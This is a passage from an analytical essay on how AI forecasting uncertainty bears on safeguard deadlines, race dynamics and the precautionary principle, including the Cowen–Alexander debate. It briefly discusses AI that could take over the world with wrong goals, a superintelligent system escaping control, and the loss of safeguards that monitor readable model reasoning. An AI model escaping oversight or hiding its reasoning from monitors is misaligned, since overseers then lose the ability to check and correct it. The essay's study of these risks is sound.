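The wider range should alarm someone who expects the danger in year 10, because it makes lateness about seven times as likely, but it should slightly reassure someone who expects the danger in year 4. For someone whose middle date is year 6, the chance of lateness is 50% whatever the width. The same evidence that AI is hard to predict can therefore move an optimist and a pessimist towards each other. This matters for arguments about whether uncertainty is a reason to worry, such as the one between the economist Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander.

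The last column gives the pessimist less reason to welcome the wider range. It shows the average time between the arrival of the danger and the arrival of the safeguards, counted as zero when the safeguards come first. The bell curve puts some arrivals in the past, and the column treats those as arriving today. With the wider range, the pessimist is less likely to be late but will spend slightly longer unprotected on average, because more of the late cases are very late. If the harm grows with the time spent unprotected, the pessimist should dislike the wider range too. If a single unprotected moment is enough for a catastrophe, only the chance of being late matters.

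An earlier expected date can raise the chance that safeguards are late as much as a wider range of dates can. Moving the optimist's mean from year 10 to year 8, with the standard deviation still at 2, also raises that chance to 15.9%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, expert estimates have recently moved earlier, and the gap between optimistic and pessimistic ones has shrunk. If so, safeguards now look more likely to be late mainly because the expected dates are earlier. The review warns that many of the preparations it recommends may not be finished in time on the shortest credible timelines.

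Real forecasts are also lopsided. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away, with nearly all of its width after the median because such AI cannot arrive before today. Adding another century to the end of the range would not change the chance that such AI arrives before safeguards due in six years, because that chance depends only on the probability assigned to the years before they are ready. Ord puts about 20% on the next five years.

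### Uncertain safeguards

The date when a safeguard will be ready is also uncertain. Suppose the danger's date is normally distributed with a mean of year 10 and a standard deviation of 2 years. A safeguard certain to be ready in year 6 has a 2.3% chance of being late. If the safeguard's date is instead normally distributed around year 6 with a standard deviation of 3 years, and is independent of the danger's date, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 years. The chance of being late rises to 13.4%, although AI is no harder to predict.

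*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who does not know how productive safety research will be. The regulator promises in advance to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI below a ceiling. The regulator also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, because a longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

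In Gan's scenario, the final model would carry about 57 times the acceptable risk without protection, so safety research has to halve the risk about 5.8 times. If the company puts all its computing power into safety, and the research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months and all of them take 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay. The regulator can keep its promises on both safety and delay only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed. The real minimum is higher, because development also needs computing power. At half the assumed productivity, the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

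Gan proposes that the company work only on safety at first and then follow its original development path. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the same development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. One version of this plan works even if research is fairly unproductive. At the lowest productivity for which it works, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knows that research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the version with the smallest loss reduces it to 4.1%. Much of the difference comes from the regulator not knowing how productive research is, although the two versions also differ in other ways. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project,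 so these results are also illustrations.

The same model separates two sources of danger. One builds up for as long as a powerful AI system is in use. The other comes with each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and unpredictability matters most directly for this second source. Slower development spreads the same advances over more months. That doesn't by itself make any advance safer, and it lengthens the time people spend using powerful systems. The extra time helps only if researchers use it to learn how to make the next system safe.

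### The cost of not knowing the date

Suppose the danger will come in either year 3 or year 9, with equal odds. A quick safety programme takes three years and works 60% of the time. A thorough one takes nine years and works 95% of the time.

| Plan (illustration) | Failure if danger comes in year 3 | Failure if danger comes in year 9 | Average failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best programme for a known date | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |
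| Quick programme, final choice | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Thorough programme, final choice | 100% | 5% | 52.5% |
| Quick programme, upgraded by year 9 | 40% | 5% | 22.5% |

If planners know the date, they can choose the right programme each time and will fail 22.5% of the time on average. If they don't know it and cannot switch later, their best option is the quick programme, which has a 40% chance of failure. Not knowing the date therefore raises the chance of failure by 17.5 percentage points.

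But the whole loss disappears if they can start with the quick programme and upgrade it in time, even though they know no more about the date than before. The danger in this example comes from combining an unknown date with a plan that nobody can change.

Upgrading is not always possible. The quick programme might be impossible to build on, or its staff might leave after the first deadline. If the upgraded version works only 80% of the time, the average failure rate is 30%, so planners recover a little over half of the loss. Not knowing the date also matters less when one date is much more likely than the other. If there is a 90% chance that the danger comes in year 3, planners who don't know the date fail only 3.5 percentage points more often than planners who do.

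Ord gave a similar example when he talked to Robert Wiblin in July 2026. Experts disagree about whether a volcano near a town will erupt within a year or after ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it plans only for evacuation and the volcano does not erupt for ten years, it will have wasted time it could have spent on the earthworks. The town can do both, because an evacuation plan is cheap and does not interfere with building them. An AI laboratory may find it harder to prepare for both possibilities if the same few researchers have to do all the work.

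Long projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, which gives it a one in five chance of coming too late and so reduces its expected value by only a fifth. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

Plans can also fail because the world around them has changed. Ord calculated that Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time implied a 28% chance that AI would first match top experts at almost every mental task during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later still. A campaign designed around the politics of the most likely term would have had about a two in three chance of targeting the wrong one.

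Poor predictability can also increase danger by causing false alarms, which may lead people to ignore later warnings. People who name a single year may lose their audience if nothing happens that year, even if they had said it was only one possibility. In March, Forethought published Ord's warning that this could happen to people worried about AI in 2027, because so many media outlets had reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a firm prediction.

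### When ignorance makes a race safer

A person planning alone cannot be worse off for learning when powerful AI will arrive, because they can ignore the information. Rivals can be worse off, because what each one knows affects how the others behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and found the least danger when no team knew how capable any team was, including itself.

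Each team in the model has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, and it chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so cutting precautions makes it faster. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Enmity, e, measures how much a team hates losing: at 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, each one settles on

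s = μ / (e × n)

or on full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two bitter rivals, e is 1 and n is 2. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the whole range of talent. Each team then chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If each team learns its own capability, the chance rises to 67%, and it is also 67% if everyone learns everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts them to stay ahead.

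These teams don't know who is ahead, which is different from not knowing when AI will arrive. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were in roughly the same position as these teams, because they knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be. Companies today can compare their models on public benchmarks.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result with a later model. In that model, rivals who learn one another's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Better information can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how close the race is. A government may learn of a dangerous ability from the same tests that show a company it is about to be overtaken.

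### Thick tails

Planners rarely know how wide their range of dates should be, so they have to estimate it from past errors, and often they have only a few. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that when people estimate a spread from limited data, they should give extreme outcomes a much higher probability than a bell curve of the estimated width would. Statisticians call the resulting distribution fat-tailed.

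Suppose a forecaster has no bias and estimates a standard deviation of one year from four past errors. If they knew that figure to be exactly right, the next result would have a 0.13% chance of coming more than three years early. Because they estimated it from four errors, the chance is 2.0%, about 15 times as high. The 2.0% comes from replacing the bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has a similar shape but thicker tails.

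| Past errors used to estimate the spread (illustration) | Chance of an error beyond three estimated standard deviations on one side |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 0.3% |
| Spread known exactly | 0.13% |

The chance rises because the four errors may have been small by luck. As a simpler case, suppose the true standard deviation is equally likely to be one year or three. An error of more than six years in one direction almost never happens if the standard deviation is one year, and happens 2.3% of the time if it is three, so the overall chance is about 1.1%. A planner who averaged the two standard deviations and used two years would put the chance at 0.13%. Nearly all the risk of an extreme error comes from the possibility that the standard deviation is large, so averaging understates the risk.

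AI forecasters are usually in a worse position because they also have to estimate their bias. If they estimate both the bias and the spread from the same four errors, the chance in the first row rises from 2.0% to 3.7%.

Drawing on 22 studies, Weitzman made what he called extremely crude guesses that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C and a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. He argued that when the probability of a disaster is small, vagueness about it makes it harder to ignore, because the vagueness thickens the tail of the probability distribution, though many people would dismiss such small and uncertain figures as unscientific.

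His argument applies less well to the date when AI becomes dangerous. Uncertainty about the spread thickens both tails, so extremely late arrivals also become more likely, and the early tail stops at the present. If someone expects dangerous AI in ten years with a standard deviation of four, an arrival three standard deviations early would have happened two years ago. Thick tails matter more for forecasts of how capable AI will be on a given date, because capability has no obvious nearby limit.

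The record of other technologies gives some idea of how much an uncertain trend matters. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, took the costs of 53 technologies, pretended not to know what happened next, and forecast each one by extending its past trend. In the simplest version of their model, costs follow a trend with random shocks that add up over time. The variance of the forecast error is then

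K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from not knowing the true trend. With five past changes, a typical error ten years ahead is about 5.5 times the size of a yearly shock, compared with 3.2 times if the forecaster knew the trend exactly. Because the second term grows with the square of the time, a short record adds little error to a forecast for next year but a great deal to one for the next decade.

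Farmer and Lafond could estimate well how far off their forecasts of technology costs would be, once they allowed for shocks that carried over from one year to the next. Some trends in their data broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. For example, they could estimate about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. But costs are easier to compare across decades than the abilities of AI models.

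Planners who trust a narrow range because two methods agree on it may be misled, since both methods can make the same error. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product companies had made. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### Do surprises tend to hurt?

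Low predictability widens the range of possible outcomes, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most of the added outcomes are bad. He gives the example of a team building its first rocket. The team will certainly be wrong about something, and the mistake is far more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it fly twice as high on half the fuel, because a rocket works only if many things are right at once. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of making a very powerful AI safe.

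This is a good argument about mistakes in a finished design. It is weaker as an argument about how hard the problem is, because people also overestimate difficulty. An engineer in the early days of space travel who knew that the heat of re-entry could destroy a spacecraft, but not that anyone could make a tile to withstand it, would have been too pessimistic. Yudkowsky could also be overestimating or underestimating the difficulty, and he has said that a good outcome would require him to be wrong about something. Like the pessimist in the deadline model, he has few sources of hope, and unpredictability is one of them.

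Algorithms improved much faster than Ajeya Cotra assumed in 2020, so developers got far more from each unit of computing power than she expected. Such gains make AI more capable but not easier to control, and they leave less time to learn how to control it.

Some surprises have made AI easier to steer. In his conversation with Wiblin, Ord called the readable reasoning of today's models an unexpected safety advantage. The advantage may not last, and Ord thinks that research that made models more capable by making their reasoning unreadable could be among the most harmful ever done. If developers adopted such a method, laboratories that relied on readable reasoning for their safeguards would lose those safeguards just as their models improved. People have also sometimes responded better than expected. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2023 that public sympathy for concerns about AI had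 made some pessimists a little more hopeful.

Many surprises are good or bad depending on who benefits from them first. An AI that unexpectedly learns to find flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal exploit them. Defenders do better if they get the model several months before attackers get a similar one, and if they use that time to repair flaws.

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* argues more generally that AI will probably change every part of life very quickly, and that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries and companies want different things. The result could therefore be very bad for people. The essay adds that an unpredictable technology makes weak institutions more dangerous. However, its main premises are about speed, and rapid change can be disastrous even when people see it coming. Unpredictability adds to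 the danger only where people would have acted on a warning. The essay claims only that disaster is possible, and deliberately gives no probability.

Surprises probably do tend to be harmful, though less strongly than the rocket example suggests. A harmful ability that nobody expected can do damage before anyone has built a safeguard against it, whereas people can take up a helpful discovery whenever they are ready.

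### How far a surprise should move an estimate

Suppose someone thinks AI progress is equally likely to be regular or hard to anticipate. They put the risk of catastrophe at 5% if progress is regular and 15% if it is hard to anticipate, so their overall estimate is 10%. They also put the chance of a big surprise next year at 40% if progress is regular and 80% if it is hard to anticipate.

| Next year (illustration) | Chance | Probability that AI is hard to anticipate | Risk of catastrophe |
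|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 60% | 66.7% | 11.7% |
| No surprise | 40% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Weighted average | | 50% | 10% |

A surprise raises the estimate by less than two points, and a year without one lowers it by two and a half. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their chances, is still exactly 10%. Anyone whose probabilities are consistent must expect their future estimate to equal their current one on average, a rule called conservation of expected evidence. People who become more worried after every surprise therefore have to become less worried when things go as predicted. If they expect to be more worried on average next year, they should be more worried now.

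Each further surprise raises the risk by less. A second independent one would raise it to 13% and a third to 13.9%, and no number of them could raise it above 15%. Surprises that share a cause would have even less effect. The example also assumes that AI is three times as dangerous when it is hard to anticipate. Someone who thought the risk was 10% either way would still think so after any number of surprises. Surprise can be evidence that AI is hard to anticipate, but showing that this makes AI more dangerous takes a separate argument, like the ones about deadlines and rigid plans.

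The rule allows people to guess which way they will change their minds, though they often misunderstand it as forbidding this. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure who won an election is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident. This is consistent with the rule because the likely small increase is balanced by a 1% chance that they will become much less confident.

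Some people can expect to become more worried about a danger they think they will survive. Carlsmith, using an example from Katja Grace, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is a waterfall, there is a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will see a sign after one mile. They will probably see no sign, and their risk will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who expects powerful AI soon but thinks it will probably be safe can expect to become more worried as it approaches. Their worry should rise only a little. A passenger who sees no sign and concludes that there is a 50% chance of death must have started with the wrong estimate or learned something else.

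Carlsmith thinks many people make a mistake of this kind about AI because a distant danger does not feel real. He imagined someone in 2023 who was 80% sure that GPT-6 would be frighteningly capable. They would put the risk of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so their estimate should already have been 42%. But if asked at the time, they might have said 10%, then jumped to 50% in shock when the model they had expected arrived.

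He made the same mistake himself. In 2021, he put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that if such AI arrived, he would be about 92% confident of surviving it. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that figure implied, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

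A consistent person can never give more than a 50% chance that their estimate of the risk will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should therefore be at least 90% sure of never reaching 1%. The same limit applies to pessimists, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%. Carlsmith adds that nobody should keep a careless estimate just to look consistent, and that it is more sensible to admit the mistake and choose a better number.

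### Counting one surprise twice

When AI reaches a milestone years ahead of a forecast, progress may be faster than the forecaster thought, more erratic, or both. People can easily count the same event as full evidence for each explanation. Suppose the four combinations in the table start out equally likely.

| Kind of progress (illustration) | Before the surprise | Chance of such a surprise | After the surprise |
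|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and regular | 25% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Fast and erratic | 25% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Slow and erratic | 25% | 40% | 19.0% |
| Slow and regular | 25% | 10% | 4.8% |

The milestone raises the probability that progress is fast from 50% to 76%, but raises the probability that progress is erratic only from 50% to 57%. It is much better evidence of speed than of erratic progress, because fast progress would often have produced it without luck.

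Someone who counts the surprise twice first concludes, correctly, that there is a 76% chance that progress is fast. Then they go back to the old forecast and ask how the surprise could have happened if progress was slow. In that case, it would have been four times as likely with erratic progress as with regular progress, so they put the probability of erratic progress at 80%. But that figure assumes progress is slow, and they have just concluded that it probably isn't. If other evidence proved that progress was fast, the surprise would not be evidence about whether it was erratic, and the probability of erratic progress would go back to 50%.

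Counting the surprise twice also inflates the estimated risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 5% without fast or erratic progress, each of these adds 10 points, and the overall estimate before the surprise is 15%. The surprise should raise that estimate to 18.3%, but counting it twice raises it to 20.6%. The error could become serious with several surprises and larger differences in risk.

### Do better forecasters worry more?

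If people who foresaw AI progress well were also more worried about extinction, that would be some reason to take their worries seriously. Researchers could look for this link in the 2022 tournament because the same people forecast both events over the next few years and the risk of extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute sorted them into four groups by accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and compared the groups' views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

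So the tournament doesn't support the claim that the best forecasters are the most frightened, or the least frightened. But it is a weak test, because many of the questions were on subjects such as hydrogen and carbon capture. Someone could forecast those very well without any particular insight into whether people will keep control of AI.

The superforecasters' worst misses were on the AI questions, but a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right about how likely it is to kill everyone. That likelihood depends on other things, such as how well safeguards work and how governments respond. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, when the institute will be able to check forecasts made about eight years ahead, but nobody will be able to score the forecasts about extinction until 70 years after that.

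## Does unpredictability justify precaution?

In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog that people should press ahead with AI because nobody can foresee where it will lead. He wrote that no one at the start of the printing press or the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. Printing helped bring about the scientific revolution and also spread the writings of Hitler and Mao, but he argued that anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He recommended "radical agnosticism", treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as pretty unlikely.

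He also explained why careful people talk themselves into expecting doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a catastrophe is easy to describe, while a good future depends on many things fitting together in ways that are hard to describe in advance. The longer people reason about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they get, and their detailed arguments give them an "illusion of predictability". He concluded that society should "take the plunge".

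Scott Alexander, who put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a respectable argument that might connect the two claims.

Perhaps Cowen was relying on base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Hardly anything has ever come close to killing everyone, so by this reasoning the risk from AI must be very low unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Alexander asks what people should conclude if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, since there are no past starships to compare it with. People can always find some other comparison, but the answer depends on which one they choose. About a hundred major inventions have appeared since farming began and none killed everyone,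 which suggests a risk from AI near 0%. But about a dozen times, a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and by Alexander's account the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100%.

If the argument is instead that extinction has a 1% probability because it is only one of a hundred ways AI could turn out, it wrongly treats scenarios as equally likely just because someone listed them separately. By the same reasoning, anyone could lower the starship's estimated danger by thinking of more reasons for the aliens' visit, such as research, missionary work or trade for uranium.

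Cowen might also have meant that a claim counts as false until someone proves it. Alexander recalls doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. But nobody had studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander is right to reject all of these, but his own rule for total ignorance has the same weakness as counting scenarios. He thinks someone who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. But if the question is whether bloxors are greeblic, plooky or neither, the same reasoning gives each answer a third. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls this way of filling in missing probabilities essentially arbitrary. Alexander's 33% doesn't depend on the rule, because he reached it by thinking about AI for a long time.

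### A stronger case for the plunge

Cowen's essay contains premises that Alexander did not quote. When an imagined reader asks whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely, Cowen answers that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so people will face radical uncertainty whatever they do about AI and may as well get something in return. He thinks AI could bring immense benefits and help with other threats to humanity. If Americans wait, China may build it instead, and he saw no prospect of an international agreement. He also supports research on making AI systems behave as people intend, and has funded some of it.

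These premises make the argument much better, but several of them are forecasts. Cowen can defend them because he says people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. But then he has to take forecasts of danger in the next few years just as seriously. In 2023, most people who worried about superhuman AI were talking about a fairly distant future. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027.

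In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explains why people who accept deep uncertainty find arguments for doom so unconvincing. He observes that some people report what their own model of the world implies, while others adjust their answer for Knightian uncertainty, by which he means gaps and errors in their model that they can't identify. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty.

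Ngo thinks the adjustment is reasonable because the hardest part of thinking about the distant future is often knowing what to ask. Someone wondering two hundred years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 could have listed every science they knew or could imagine and still missed computer science. When people who make this adjustment hear that the risk of extinction is 90%, they tend to reply that nobody can predict the future that well, and the two sides never discuss the reasons behind the number.

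Heavily discounting an argument for catastrophe can still leave a large risk. Suppose a detailed argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe, and a listener thinks there is only a 20% chance that the argument is right about the problem. If the listener would otherwise put the risk at 1%, their overall estimate is 18.8%. If they would otherwise put it at 30%, it is 42%. Even someone who gives the argument a 5% chance of being right, and would otherwise put the risk at 1%, ends up above 5%. A commenter on Ngo's post similarly argued that doubting your model helps only if the view you would hold without it is reassuring.

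Another commenter suggested a more charitable reading of Cowen, in which modern civilisation has done well by letting people act on their own judgement when nobody knew what would happen, and should continue to do so. This argument relies on the policy's record, so it doesn't require an estimate of AI's danger, and it is probably the best version of Cowen's view. But a policy with a small chance of killing everyone would have an excellent record until it failed. Governments also made exceptions during that successful period, most obviously for nuclear weapons.

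### Versions of the precautionary principle

People who draw the opposite conclusion from uncertainty usually appeal to the precautionary principle, but they mean different things by it. In its mildest form, it bars governments from using a lack of scientific certainty as an excuse to postpone affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm, but it doesn't require anyone to act. The 1992 United Nations climate convention contains a statement of this kind. Cowen could accept it, since he already supports safety research without proof that AI is dangerous.

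The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) quotes, goes further by calling for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It leaves open how strong the precautions should be.

Under a stricter version, the developer bears the burden of proof, and an activity should not go ahead unless people fully understand the harm it might do. The Future of Life Institute's open letter made a similar demand, which is harder for developers to meet when AI is unpredictable.

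But if developers had to understand every possible harm, they could never release a general-purpose model, even a harmless one. Medicines regulators also put the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but they accept trials that leave some side effects undiscovered. Somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough for AI, and its unpredictability doesn't settle that.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

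A more precise version uses the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Gardiner illustrated the rule in a 2006 essay that Sunstein discusses. In the example, the first option is that you either receive $100 or get shot, and the second is that you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, you should probably choose the second. If you knew that the first carried a one in ten million chance of being shot, and that the second would almost certainly get you the slap, you might reasonably choose the first.

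The numbers below are invented, and 0 stands for life without advanced AI.

| Option (illustration) | If AI is manageable | If AI is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Two-year delay to build safeguards | 95 | −100 | −100 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who follows maximin will choose the ban, and would still choose it if the benefits of AI were a hundred times larger. For someone who wants the highest average result, the best choice depends on the probability that AI is dangerous. Full speed is best if that probability is below about 0.55%, the ban if it is above about 49%, and the delay in between. People who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 40% can therefore agree on the delay.

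Sunstein recommends this kind of calculation when officials know the rough limits of a problem but not the probabilities. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, they should adopt it. He also shows that maximin can give silly results. It would lead officials to ban a new technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, if nobody knew how likely either result was. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule generally a terrible idea for regulation, though attractive in some cases, such as when the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable.

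Gardiner also wants to limit the rule. He borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin to argue about justice:

- People lack reliable probabilities, or have good reason to doubt the ones they have.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they reject have outcomes they could not accept.

Gardiner argued that climate change met all of these conditions. On the condition about gains, he cited an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost 2% of world output. The economist Thomas Schelling had calculated that a 2% loss would delay the doubling of US income per person from 2060 to 2062, a delay that few people would risk a disaster to avoid.

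A two-year delay to AI looks similar. In the table, full speed gains only 5 points over the delay if all goes well and loses 900 more if it doesn't, so maximin is a sensible way to choose between them. But the ban gives up 95 points compared with the delay. Most people would care about that, so Gardiner's conditions fail and the ban needs some other justification. Even a delay could do serious harm to some people, who may die waiting for a cure that AI would have produced.

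*There is no core to precaution* questions whether a single rule can determine when precaution is justified. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. If so, each precaution against AI needs its own justification.

### What forecasting misses add

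The record of missed forecasts supports Gardiner's first condition, that probabilities are unreliable. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were far off about test scores, so it is reasonable to put less trust in anyone's estimate of how people will cope with machines smarter than they are.

Some economists argue that people are never without probabilities, because their choices always imply some. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, yet the dogs can still face real uncertainty. But he concedes that total ignorance is rare, and that officials can often say that a risk lies between, say, 1% and 5%. AI forecasters aren't totally ignorant either, since they have predicted results on familiar benchmarks fairly well a year ahead. Their misses are a good reason to use a wider range of probabilities rather than give up on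 probabilities.

Most of the missed forecasts underestimated how capable AI would become, which makes it harder to argue that the gains from AI matter little. A model that unexpectedly helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis might also unexpectedly help to cure a disease. Rapid progress increases the potential benefits as well as the risks, so a ban now seems to give up more than it would have in 2022.

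A forecasting error can't show that the outcome might be unacceptable. That takes a separate argument about what AI systems would try to do, what they could do and whether people could stop them. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that scholars disagree about much of the precautionary principle but agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. AISI's hacking tests are much stronger evidence for the possibility of a disastrous cyberattack than for the possibility of extinction.

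Judgements of what is realistic can also become outdated. Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster thought the same of nuclear power. Sunstein, who has some sympathy with their reasoning, thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

Some people are cautious for reasons unrelated to unpredictability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who decide pessimistically because they cannot assign sharp probabilities from people who give more weight to bad outcomes. A surprising benchmark score might affect the first group's decisions, but the second group would want strict rules even if forecasts of AI were perfect.

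The worst surprise might also be something that nobody has listed as a possibility. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes an argument that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will make the less familiar option look better than it is. In one version of the paper's own rule, the cautious option is preferable when

weight on unlisted outcomes × least gain from caution there > weighted cost of caution in listed outcomes

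Suppose someone gives a weight of 10% to outcomes they haven't listed, and thinks caution would gain at least 50 points if one of them happened. Caution is then worthwhile even if it loses up to 5 points in the outcomes they have listed. Forecasting misses may be a reason to raise the 10%, but they are a reason to raise the 50 points only if surprises are usually harmful, which is probably true of AI but far from certain.

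### The dangers of being careful

Sunstein's main objection to maximin is that precautions bring costs and risks of their own. If governments eliminated every worst case involving AI, people would lose extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. A poorly informed society could also spend everything it had on removing one unlikely catastrophe after another, leaving nothing for dangers that were slightly less terrible but had a 90% chance of happening.

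Restriction might even cause a catastrophe. A careful country could ban advanced AI and leave a careless one to build it, or everyone could give up a tool that would have stopped a pandemic. In the table, this would change the ban's worst outcome from 0 to −1,000. If a delay could backfire in the same way, every option would have the same worst outcome, and maximin would give policymakers no basis for choosing between them. They would have to judge which catastrophe was more likely, although maximin is meant to work without probabilities.

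The effects of restriction are hard to predict too. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody can be sure whether many AI policies would raise or lower the risk. They especially criticize nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. If everyone has to rely on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them affects every product built on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only researchers at the approved companies would have the access needed for deep safety research, and a single theft could defeat the whole policy.

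But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their preferred approach has the opposite weakness. Making powerful models widely available would help people defend themselves against ordinary misuse, but it could also let a superintelligent system escape control. Their objection also applies more to some precautions than others. A ban could plausibly backfire, but it is harder to see how requiring companies to report accidents could lead to disaster.

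Critics have long complained that strict versions of the precautionary principle forbid everything. If people must avoid any action that might conceivably end in catastrophe, they can neither build AI nor ban it, because either might conceivably do so. The philosopher Daniel Steel answers that a precaution has to be proportional, which he says involves two requirements. The version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out, and people should prefer the less burdensome of the precautions that pass this test.

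Steel's reply works if officials require some evidence that a harm is plausible. Requiring companies to test models before release would easily meet this standard. A long ban by one country might not, because a rival could plausibly take the lead. Without a minimum standard of evidence, the mere possibility of harm counts against every precaution as well as against the danger it is meant to prevent. This limits arguments from ignorance, because insisting that nobody knows anything about AI's future makes it easier to claim that precautions are dangerous as well as that AI is.

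Another reply is that some mistakes are permanent. A government can lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can reverse extinction or take back a model that people have downloaded. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason for caution about publishing a model than about training one that stays inside a company. Gardiner cites economists who worry that conventional analysis can't properly account for irreversible damage.

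Delay can have permanent effects too. Patients die waiting for treatments, and a lost lead over a rival may never return. Governments are also slow to remove rules they no longer need, and Alexander joked that Americans had designed their society for "excellence at strangling innovation". That slowness is a reason to doubt that a temporary restriction would stay temporary.

Others conclude from unpredictability that governments should write fewer rules in advance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that regulation based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody could have known about, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. This argument is sensible when the harm is bad tax advice or wrongly rejected job applicants, but it fails when the harm would leave nobody able to learn from it.

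### Can governments use probabilities of extinction?

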